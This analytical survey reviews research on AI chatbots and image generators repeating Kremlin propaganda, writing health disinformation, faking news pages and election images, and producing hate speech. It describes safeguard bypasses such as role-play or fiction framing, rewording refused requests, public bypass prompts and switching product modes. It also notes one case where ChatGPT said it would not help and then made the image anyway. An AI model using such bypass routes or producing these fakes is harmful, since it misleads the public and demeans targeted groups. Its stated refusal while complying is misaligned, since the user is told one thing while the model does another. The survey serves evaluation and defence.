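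Leaked documents suggest that other Russian operators have the same aim. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. The documents set out plans for imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. The plan for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages. In Armenia, at least three sites went up before their hosting company blocked them.

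The documents are good evidence of intent, but they reveal little about whether the plans succeeded. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. A plan for 200,000 pages may have been written to impress its funders.

### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard's regular monitor, with its neutral, leading and malicious prompts, allows a comparison over time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gave these results for ten chatbots, except for the bottom row, which is simply what remains:

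| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard blames web search for the increase in false answers. Chatbots that used to decline questions about the news now look for an answer online, and sometimes find one on a propaganda site. The table also shows that debunking became more common. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if declining to answer counts as a failure.

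Much of the increase comes from the chatbots answering more prompts. In August 2024 they answered 69% of the prompts, and 26% of those answers were false. If they had answered every prompt with the same accuracy, the share of prompts that got a false answer would have risen from 18% to 26%, even without any influence from propaganda sites. The other nine percentage points could come from bad search results, but also from harder claims, since NewsGuard uses current ones each time. Some of the refusals in 2024 were presumably correct, because a third of the prompts are attempts to obtain false content.

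The rate has since fallen slightly, or perhaps only fluctuated. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at over 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026. The broader failure rate, which also counts declining to answer, fell from the 40% that NewsGuard (2025) reported for June 2025 to 35% in August. Each round tests only ten claims, so one or two that are unusually hard to check can move the average by several points.

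That average also counts every chatbot equally, regardless of how many people use it. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, the rates in August 2025 were as high as 57% for Inflection's Pi and 47% for Perplexity. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, or from two false answers to five on 30 prompts, and Claude's did not change.

NPR and NewsGuard ran a different test in mid-July 2026, and NPR said in its headline that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each narrative and put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked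 why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

A false-claim rate of 28% is close to a debunking rate of about 75%, which implies a failure rate of about 25%. But NPR left out malicious prompts, which should have made its test easier, and it scored more strictly, counting an answer as a failure if any part of it was muddled. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and included a caution only in the sixth paragraph. The two results are therefore weak evidence of any improvement between January and July.

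NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which NewsGuard's monitor does not do. It counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a first page of search results only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the narratives. A person who switches from a chatbot to a traditional search is therefore not necessarily safer from planted pages.

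Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, and a much larger study supports the point. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the question came from one, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models did present the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time. This figure for agreement is a better guide than NewsGuard's to what someone reading about the war will encounter, but it cannot simply replace NewsGuard's, because agreeing with a narrative is not quite the same as repeating a specific false claim.

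### Planted pages or missing ones?

Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots repeat propaganda because of data voids rather than grooming. The term "data voids" comes from research on search engines and refers to topics on which few reliable pages exist. A chatbot that searches for such a topic has to rely on the pages it finds, which may be propaganda even if nobody wrote them with chatbots in mind.

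Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and found that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its scoring scheme, used obscure prompts designed to evade safeguards, and counted some answers as repeating a false claim even though they had flagged it as disinformation. In April 2025 they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts of their own choosing, five of them from NewsGuard. They ran each prompt on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

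Only 21 of the answers (5%) supported the disinformation. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot, and just four of those used the site to back a false claim. About ten others presented Pravda as one side of conflicting reports, which gives it more credibility than it deserves. Nearly all 34 citations were in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

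That inference is weaker than the data behind it. Planted pages would be most effective on subjects that nobody else has covered, so planting would also produce citations confined to obscure subjects. A propagandist can even create the void by inventing an event, which reporters will not have covered. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. Thirteen prompts, all in English, are also a small sample for settling the matter.

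The Global Disinformation Index assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and presented it as true in 28% of those, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral repeated the claim in 71% of its answers and presented it as true in 48% of those, or about a third of all its answers.

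One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact.

GDI's 70% differs from Greene and Shapiro's figure of under 10% largely because they asked different questions, though GDI also counted answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. A study by the think tank Demos falls in between. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them.

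Chatbots can cite unreliable sources or repeat false claims even when reliable pages exist. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that questions about peace talks drew twice as many citations of Russian state-attributed sources as questions about Ukrainian refugees. News organisations around the world cover the peace talks, so reliable pages are not scarce, although some of those citations may have been for Russia's official position. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing fact checks on them. Some answers improved, but several models still gave misinformation afterwards. A reliable page helps only if the search finds it and the model uses it over the others.

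Chatbots can also repeat falsehoods that were not planted for them. Lawfare distinguishes attempts to corrupt AI systems from false stories that spread so widely that they eventually turn up in search results, such as those of Storm-1516, a Russian operation that creates false news sites. The chatbot's answer does not reveal whether the page it drew on was meant for AI systems or human readers.

A more direct test is to remove the suspect pages and ask again, which GDI did with Claude by excluding 191 sites from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the exclusion and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was 10 without the exclusion and 13 with it, a difference too small to mean anything. Other pages probably carried the same claims. Blocking known propaganda sites may therefore make a chatbot's citations more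 respectable while leaving its answers much the same.

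## What false content the models produce

Planted pages deceive people who ask honest questions, but some users deliberately ask for false text or pictures. The response depends on the product, the subject and the medium. In a 2025 test, ChatGPT refused every request for false health text, but in December 2026 it made nearly every fake newspaper page that testers requested.

### Health text

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* is the fullest comparison of consumer chatbots. Its research team, which included several of the researchers who had tested hostile system instructions, sent 90 requests to each of six chatbots between 27 and 30 November 2025, starting a new conversation for each request. The requests covered six false claims: that sunscreen causes cancer, that sugar causes cancer, that alkaline diets cure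 cancer, that vaccines cause autism, that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and that genetically modified foods are a tool of population control. Of the 90 requests, 30 asked for the false text directly, 30 gave the model a character to play, and 30 presented the text as fiction.

Two reviewers, who never disagreed, counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

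| Answers that counted as disinformation | Plain request (30) | Role-play (30) | Fiction (30) | All (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 (60%) |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 (64%) |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 (67%) |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 (73%) |

Gemini refused all 30 plain requests but complied with 58 of the 60 disguised ones. It would have scored as high as Claude on a test that used only plain requests. The researchers conclude that Gemini's guardrails respond mainly to how a request is phrased. Grok, however, wrote the false text less often when asked to play a character than when simply asked for the text.

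ChatGPT and Claude refused every request, which is a strong result, but 90 refusals out of 90 are still compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 4%, and the researchers did not press the chatbots after a refusal. Results can also change as companies update their products. In a 2023 test, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, wrote health disinformation in response to plain requests, but neither ChatGPT nor Gemini did so in 2025. Copilot refused every plain request in 2023 but complied with nearly half of them in 2025.

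ChatGPT's clean record seems to conflict with *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, in which a GPT-4o system reached through Copilot produced disinformation in 35 of 50 cases. Repeated attempts explain part of the gap. When a model refused a plain request, the researchers tried up to three more times with fictional or role-play framings and counted the case as disinformation if any attempt worked. The Copilot system complied in 19 cases at the first request, 15 at the second and one at the fourth. It therefore complied with 38% of plain requests, not far from the 47% that Copilot showed in November with a newer model.

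The rate for plain requests was 38% in one study and zero in the other, probably because of differences in the product and its version. Persistence cannot explain the gap. In tests in February and March 2025, GPT models resisted better in Copilot than in ChatGPT, which the researchers attributed to extra safeguards in Copilot. By November ChatGPT resisted far better than Copilot, even though the two products ran closely related OpenAI models. OpenAI had apparently strengthened the model, the filters around it or both, and Copilot had not gained the same protection.

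The 50 cases came from 50 patient records but used only 14 claims, one for each medical specialty. Some claims were obviously false, such as that smoking is good for health. Others required medical knowledge to judge, such as that patients with lupus cannot have children. A few had no clear answer, such as that coffee is bad for the heart. An essay against coffee can be one-sided without being disinformation, so the 70% figure may overstate how often the system wrote something false.

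### What makes the text convincing

The same researchers asked for two references from peer-reviewed journals with every text. Across the seven models they tested, 336 of the 600 references (56%) did not exist, and another 51 (8.5%) were real publications that did not support the text. A quick search exposes an invented reference, but a reader has to open a real publication to find that it does not support the text.

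The GPT-4o system in Copilot invented 27 of its 70 references and misused two. The other 41 were genuine and matched what it had written. The researchers note that Copilot may have searched the web automatically. Some of the debatable claims probably had real support. This system refused more often than the other six, but when it complied, its references were the hardest to dismiss.

References are one of several signs of expertise that a model can imitate. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "synthetic authority" for the credibility that a message gains by impersonating a real clinician or inventing one. The review describes generated texts with scientific-looking citations and testimonials from patients and clinicians who do not exist. Readers reasonably use such signs as shortcuts because a person normally needs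 training or research to produce them, but a language model can add them to a false claim as easily as to a true one.

Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, compared generated misinformation with what people post on Reddit. They used GPT-3.5 to draft 109 bypass prompts for three claims: that COVID-19 vaccines are linked to mpox, that the pandemic was a hoax, and that colloidal silver, a liquid sold as an alternative remedy, is safe for babies and other vulnerable people. They ran each prompt three times on each of three models and had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the 981 answers. The prompts produced misinformation 89% of the time on a small Llama 3.1 model, 86% on GPT-3.5 and 81% on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

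Those rates do not show how easily an ordinary user would succeed, because the researchers kept only prompts that had already worked on GPT-3.5. The generated texts built structured arguments, while misinformation posts on Reddit relied more on personal experience. Both cited fake sources. A simple statistical classifier distinguished generated misinformation from Reddit misinformation with 99% accuracy, but was only 86.5% accurate at separating false health posts on Reddit from accurate ones.

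The 99% probably overstates how recognisable generated text is. Hussain and colleagues told the models to be concise and authoritative, so the style they found was partly the one they had requested. The generated texts also covered only three claims, while the Reddit posts covered many health topics, so a classifier could score well by recognising the topic. A model asked for a rambling personal story about a bad reaction to a vaccine might produce text that is much harder to recognise as generated.

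### Health images and videos

A picture can suggest that something is safe without stating it. Chu, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images*, tested ten image generators in May 2025 with plain requests that did not try to bypass safeguards. They asked for pictures that presented tanning beds as healthy, vaping as healthy, alcohol in pregnancy as safe, teenage smokers as cool, and overweight people as lazy and useless. They sent each generator ten wordings for each theme, twice each, for a total of 100 requests. Reviewers judged whether each image conflicted with public health guidance.

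Of the 1,000 results, 521 (52%) were classed as potentially harmful. The rate was 98% for Reve, 89% for Stability AI's Dream Studio, 65% for Midjourney, 64% for Gemini, 21% for Meta AI, 9% for Adobe Firefly and zero for ChatGPT. Gemini's results depended heavily on the theme. It produced a potentially harmful image for 18 of 20 requests about vaping but only one of 20 about alcohol in pregnancy.

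To check that low rates did not come from generators refusing everything, the researchers removed the harmful part of each request and sent it again. ChatGPT produced all 100 images. But this was an easy test, because a request for a picture promoting tanning beds became a request for a picture of a person. Asking for a poster warning about the dangers of tanning beds would have better tested whether ChatGPT also refuses legitimate health requests.

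In June 2025 the researchers sent 50 similar requests to each of two video generators. OpenAI's Sora produced harmful videos for 26 (52%) and Google's Flow for 15 (30%). Sora made a harmful video for all ten requests about cool teenage smokers, although OpenAI's ChatGPT had produced no harmful images in 20 requests on that theme. This suggests that a company's record with one product may not predict how its others will respond.

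The study's "harmful" category covers more than false content. A picture of a teenager who looks cool with a cigarette contains no factual claim, and the images of overweight people are mainly demeaning. The study therefore measures how readily the tools mislead, glamorise health risks and stigmatise people.

### Fabricated news

A more direct test for news is to ask for a picture or video of a specific false story. NewsGuard has done this with three tools from OpenAI and Google, using claims that were already spreading or that fact-checkers had debunked.

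| Tool | Test published | Requested material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sora 2 | October 2025 | Videos of 20 false claims | 16 claims (80%) |
| Google's Nano Banana Pro | December 2025 | Images of 30 false claims | 30 claims (100%) |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.6 | December 2026 | Newspaper pages for 18 false claims, each in two languages | 33 of 36 requests (92%) |

The percentages can't be used to rank the tools because the tests used different claims and rules. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora*, left out six claims about named public officials because OpenAI says that Sora does not depict public figures without their consent. They also reworded each refused request up to twice. Sora made videos for 11 of the 20 claims at the first request and for five more after rewording. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation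 Superspreader*, needed only one request per claim. Nano Banana Pro complied with all nine of their requests involving public figures, including Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky.

Most of the Sora videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading out the false claim. Some were more convincing than the material that first spread the claim. For example, the false story that US immigration officers had detained a toddler originally spread with a blurry, cropped picture, but Sora produced a realistic video of the scene.

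The tools sometimes added convincing details that nobody had requested. NewsGuard asked Nano Banana Pro for an image of a broadcast by the US channel MSNBC, and the result showed one of the channel's real anchors. NewsGuard also requested an image of a statement supposedly posted online by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. Her name was not in the request, but the image showed it next to an invented social media handle. These details attach the claim to someone the audience may recognise, as a reference does in a health article.

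ChatGPT also put false stories under the mastheads of real newspapers. *Klingbeil und Epstein* (Wannenmacher, 2026), a fact-check for the Austrian organisation Mimikama, examined two of the fake front pages from NewsGuard's latest test. Both carried a story that the German politician Lars Klingbeil had visited the private island of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. NewsGuard had not specified a newspaper, but ChatGPT used the masthead of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in one image and the *Wall Street Journal* in the other. The real US edition of the *Journal* for the date on the fake had a large photograph of a snowy street in Nashville.

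Below the fake *Journal* page, ChatGPT warned the user not to share the image as a real report. The warning was part of the chat, so anyone who received only the image would not see it.

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* describes an August 2026 test by CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom. Reporters asked four chatbots to make graphics presenting eight false claims as posts from real news outlets. In one run, ChatGPT wrote that it could not help make such a graphic, then made it anyway. This is likely because separate parts of the system handle the written reply and the image, and the refusal in one did not stop the other.

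ChatGPT made most of the requested fakes at the first attempt and the rest after minor rewording or similar tricks. Its images were the most convincing of the four chatbots'. Gemini complied more directly, but its images had visible flaws such as garbled text. Copilot imitated the German television news programme *Tagesschau* but always added a small label identifying the image as AI-generated. Meta AI produced a result in only one case, and it left out the false claim.

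ChatGPT's willingness to imitate a news outlet also depended on the outlet. It imitated *Tagesschau*, the tabloid *Bild* and CORRECTIV itself, but not the *New York Times* or the BBC. *Grosse Sicherheitslücken bei ChatGPT* (Sommerhalder, 2026) reports that chatbots could also fake posts from existing Swiss media and that the weaknesses lay mainly with ChatGPT. OpenAI did not tell CORRECTIV why its safeguards seemed to vary by outlet or country. If OpenAI keeps a list of protected brands, the list has gaps even in the United States, as the fake *Wall Street Journal* page shows.

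These results look very different from ChatGPT's perfect score on health images in May 2025. OpenAI had changed its image model by then, and the subject was also different. Its guardrails may detect an image that promotes vaping more readily than one that looks like a newspaper, since mock front pages have many innocent uses, such as birthday presents and film props. None of the three NewsGuard tests included innocent requests, so they do not show how many of these a stricter rule would block.

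### Elections

The gap between text and images is clearest for elections. A second article by Wannenmacher (2026), *KI-Modelle widersprechen Wahlmythen*, summarises an August 2026 study by the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute. The institute collected 220 chatbot answers about well-known conspiracy theories on US elections, and none of the chatbots endorsed the central false claims. However, all six image generators produced at least some convincing fake election pictures.

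The details in the chatbots' answers were still often unreliable. Of the 120 answers the institute scored, about a third contained a factual error, about a third had problems with their sources, and 55% had at least one of these faults. A voter could therefore get the right answer about a conspiracy theory along with a wrong detail or a poor source.

Those questions tested what a chatbot tells someone who asks about an election myth, not what it writes for someone who wants to spread one. NPR's test of foreign propaganda has the same limit, because it used only neutral and leading questions. Chatbots did much worse when asked directly for disinformation in the earlier study of election operations and in NewsGuard's voice test, so a chatbot that corrects a myth for a voter may still write a speech promoting it.

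Image and video tools readily illustrated false claims of election fraud. During Moldova's election in September 2025, Russian media falsely claimed that officials had torn up ballots, some people had voted twice and others had stuffed ballot boxes. Sora made videos of all three claims, each in under five minutes. Nano Banana Pro made a picture of unauthorised people going through a ballot drop box in Arizona.

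Such pictures are difficult to filter because the scene may be harmless. A person reaching into a ballot box could be an election worker doing their job, and the picture becomes false only when a caption presents it as a crime at a particular time and place. This difficulty does not apply to most of the fake broadcasts and front pages, where the false claim appears as readable text in the image or as speech in the video.

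The Brennan Center also found that safeguards varied between settings of the same product. One model refused a request in its fast mode but produced a similar image in a creative or reasoning mode. Testing only the default setting can therefore miss a weakness that any user could find by changing a menu option.

### Why a compliance rate does not measure harm

Researchers differ on whether false content with a warning counts as a failure. In the evaluation of six health chatbots, an answer with a clear disclaimer counted as safe. NewsGuard counted the fake *Wall Street Journal* page as a failure even though ChatGPT had added a warning below it. That page might have passed under the health researchers' rule. The health evaluation may have been too lenient, because a user can delete a disclaimer from a text about as easily as they can crop a warning from a picture.

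A rate also gives every failure the same weight. An essay against coffee counts as much as one that claims an alkaline diet cures cancer, although the second could lead a patient to abandon treatment. A rate also doesn't reflect how many people use a product. A chatbot that complies with 5% of requests for disinformation produces as much of it as one that complies with every request but receives a twentieth as many. ChatGPT reaches 71% of AI users in Germany, according to a figure cited by Notebookcheck, so a small weakness in ChatGPT could matter more than a large one in a little-used image generator.

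How much harm a tool adds also depends on what people could have done without it. The toddler story spread with only a blurry picture, and people faked newspaper pages long before chatbots could make them. The tools reduce the time and skill needed to make such fakes, which matters most for people who would otherwise not have bothered.

Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence linking AI-generated health misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or to injured patients. Most of the tests described here measure only what the models produce. Chu and colleagues say the real-world effect of their images is unknown, and NewsGuard did not measure how many people saw or believed ChatGPT's front pages.

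The videos Sora refuses to make in a test can resemble ones that have already spread widely. In the test, it refused to make videos for four claims, including one that the US National Guard had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. By then, other users had made three Sora videos that people cited as proof that police had detained and pepper-sprayed anti-fascist protesters. Rubinson and Chomnalez report that those videos drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and that many viewers seemed to believe them despite the Sora watermark.

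## What hateful and sexist content the models produce

Most hate speech is easier to recognise than false news. In recent tests, some OpenAI models wrote no hate speech, while other models still wrote it freely. Guardrails do much worse when an insult depends on context, or when someone requests a sexualised picture of a real woman without asking for nudity.

### Hateful text with and without a bypass

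In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write about 34 identity groups, defined by race, religion, origin, gender, sexual orientation or disability. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and four small open-weight models (Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT). For each group, they used three negative requests and three positive or neutral ones. They sent every request on its own and with each of two published bypass prompts, and sent each version three times. This produced 11,016 texts.

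Three of the researchers labelled the texts by hand, following the UN's definition of hate speech. Two read each text, and the third read it if the first two disagreed. Their agreement was high, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was lower for OPT (0.61), whose texts were evidently harder to judge.

| Result | Plain requests (3,672) | With a bypass prompt (7,344) |
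|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 340 (9%) | 3,301 (45%) |
| Not hateful | 2,051 (56%) | 2,146 (29%) |
| Refused | 1,281 (35%) | 1,897 (26%) |

The bypass prompts made hateful answers five times as common, but refusals fell by only nine percentage points, so much of the increase came from what the models wrote when they did answer. Only 918 of the 1,836 requests to GPT-3.5 asked for something negative, yet it gave 1,079 hateful answers. At least 161 of these must have come from requests for something positive or neutral, presumably with a bypass prompt attached. Shen and colleagues suggest that such prompts make a model's language more toxic. The 45% figure therefore reflects both fewer refusals and more abusive answers.

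Some users don't need a bypass prompt because someone else has already written the hostile instructions. Shen and colleagues found a customised version of ChatGPT called "Hate" in OpenAI's GPT Store, described as hating everything. A user only had to ask it for a Facebook post to get hateful text. Modi and colleagues had found the same weakness in the store with health disinformation.

### The same requests in 2026

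Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the experiment and added three newer models. GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B are from OpenAI. Mistral-7B, also open-weight, is from the French company Mistral. Each model again received 1,836 requests.

| Hateful texts out of 1,836 | HateBench | Replication |
|---|---|---|
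| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 1,253 |

The counts rose for the four older open-weight models, even though Becker and colleagues used the same versions as before, partly because the labelling was done differently. The team could not label 16,524 texts by hand, so it used another OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, for most of the labelling. The researchers then checked 900 texts themselves and disagreed with the model's labels on 112 of them (12.4%). In 58 of those cases only GPT-5-mini labelled the text as hateful, and in 19 only the human reader did.

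The judge's tendency to label texts as hateful inflates the counts, but probably not by enough to explain the rise between the two experiments. When it relabelled the original HateBench texts, it found about 450 more hateful ones than the human readers had, whereas the four unchanged models produced about 1,100 more in the second experiment than in the first. Their refusals also dropped from 2,054 to 344, and Becker and colleagues could not find out why because the published HateBench data leave out refusals. A difference of a few hundred texts between the two columns may therefore mean little.

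The zeros are more convincing. The judge mostly erred in the opposite direction, and it agreed with the human readers on every text they checked from GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20B. But the zeros support only a fairly narrow conclusion, because both bypass prompts were old and public, and OpenAI had ample opportunity to train its models against them or block them. Neither prompt still worked on GPT-4, and only one still worked on GPT-3.5. A user with a new bypass might have had more success.

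GPT-5-nano also got its zero by refusing most requests, turning down 1,521 and answering 315. The experiment contained 306 plain requests for something positive or neutral, so the model probably answered those and refused almost everything else, including requests for kind words that came with a bypass prompt. That would inconvenience few honest users, since they would rarely attach a bypass prompt.

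Mistral-7B, by contrast, refused only six requests. It gave 1,253 hateful answers but received only 918 negative requests, so at least 335 of those answers came from positive or neutral requests. GPT-OSS-20B is also open-weight but wrote no hate speech, so developers can train a model to refuse these requests even if they release it publicly.

None of the nine models was a leading commercial chatbot in 2026, and the experiment included neither Gemini nor Claude. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on a related task, writing persuasive text on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models complied with almost none of the requests on extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all the persuasion requests without any bypass. Persuading someone to join an extremist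 movement is different from insulting a group, so these results don't show how the leading chatbots would perform on HateBench. They are still a reason not to assume that every company has improved as OpenAI has.

### How well detectors recognise hateful text

Shen and colleagues built their collection mainly to test hate-speech detectors, the classifiers that social media platforms use to find abuse and AI companies use as filters. A detector can miss hateful text or flag harmless text, and the F1 score accounts for both errors. It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful and recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags.

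Suppose that a collection contains 160 hateful texts, and a detector flags 100 texts, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62. A perfect detector scores 1. Shen and colleagues calculated the score once for hateful texts and once for non-hateful ones, and reported the average. These are their results for four of the eight detectors, with human-written comments from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for comparison:

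| F1 score | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Moderation (OpenAI) | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective (Google) | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |

The detectors generally did better on generated text than on human comments, even though many were trained on human writing. But all eight scored lower on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's. Perspective's score fell from 0.878 to 0.621, below its score on human comments, and the score of OpenAI's own detector fell almost as much.

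Shen and colleagues conclude that current detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models. Perspective's main problem was flagging harmless text as hateful. It cleared 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Combined with the F1 scores, these figures imply that it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's.

Swearing was a large part of the reason. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its non-hateful texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, sometimes to praise a group more emphatically. The bypass prompts probably caused some of this swearing, since Becker and colleagues noticed profanity in texts written under them even when the content was not hateful. Perspective might therefore do better on text that GPT-4 writes without those prompts.

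Detectors' scores also depend heavily on the names of groups. Shen and colleagues removed words one at a time from 1,000 texts and measured the change in the detectors' scores. For Perspective, TweetHate and OpenAI's detector, the most influential word was "gay". In the replication, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. Those 595 texts outnumber the generated ones about any single group, so they presumably include human-written comments. One of the wrongly flagged texts was by someone who was glad to be gay. Becker and colleagues attribute the problem to their chosen thresholds, the scores above which a text counts as hateful. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer of these texts but miss more real abuse.

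The rest of the replication largely confirmed the detector results. On GPT-4's original texts, Perspective scored 0.613 and OpenAI's newer detector scored 0.658, the same as its predecessor in the first study. Both teams also found that people who deliberately alter hateful text can get most of it past the detectors.

### Hate without slurs

Implicit hate attacks a group without using a slur or an open insult. An article might list only the crimes that members of one minority have committed, in neutral language, and end by asking whether a town can stay safe with such neighbours. Every statement in it could be true, but the article would still be hateful because of the facts it selects and the conclusion it is meant to lead readers to.

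Words like "inferior" also strongly influence the scores in HateBench, but a detector that relies on them has little evidence to use here. Becker and colleagues describe SoftHateBench, a benchmark that presents hostility as reasoned argument that stays within a platform's written rules. Many systems that catch open hate fail on these versions. Becker and colleagues also cite persistent failures on implicit hate and slang in Southeast Asian languages that have little training data. Detectors built specially for implicit hate do better, so the weakness is not a fixed limit of the technology.

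Trained refusal probably has the same weakness. A model can easily learn to decline a request for insults about immigrants, but a request for an essay on immigration and crime is harder to judge because it may come from a student or a propagandist. The essay may also serve the propagandist better than a tirade, because a newspaper might print it.

The experiments provide less evidence about hateful arguments than about open abuse. HateBench used simple requests, and the answers averaged 66 words, which leaves little room for an argument. A model could give no hateful answers to those requests and still write the article about the dangerous neighbours.

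### Racist videos

Pictures can carry implicit hate even more easily than text, because the same image can be harmless in one setting and a racist insult in another. For example, a harmless video of a monkey in a restaurant becomes racist when someone labels the monkey as a Black customer.

In July 2025 the US watchdog Media Matters reported that racist AI-generated videos had spread on TikTok soon after Google released its video generator, Veo 3, on 20 May. *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* (Richards, 2025) describes videos that used images of monkeys to promote stereotypes about Black people, and others with antisemitic themes. One video had more than 14.2 million views, according to Hip-Hop Wired's *Google Veo 3 Used To Generate Racist Videos*.

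Other videos were more explicit. The technology news site CTech described one in which a prisoner in front of a smoking chimney at a Nazi death camp jokes about the smell and says he is going to take a shower. In another, a soldier in Ku Klux Klan robes chases a Black man. A filter that checked finished videos for Nazi camps or Klan robes could have caught both, though it would also have to let through history lessons and films about racism.

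Richards linked the videos to Veo 3 by a "Veo" label, by mentions of the tool or AI in captions, hashtags or usernames, or by visible signs of generation such as garbled text. All of them ran for no more than eight seconds or consisted of clips of that length, which was Veo's limit at the time. The evidence is strong for labelled videos and weaker for the rest, and Richards says only that people were "seemingly" using Veo. TikTok doesn't show the request behind a video, so viewers cannot tell whether its maker had to get round a guardrail or made an innocuous request, such as one for a monkey, that needed no bypass.

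The visible label made little difference to the insult, because a racist cartoon, unlike a fake news broadcast, doesn't have to fool viewers to be insulting. Media Matters gave the same reason why these videos deserve attention even when nobody believes them.

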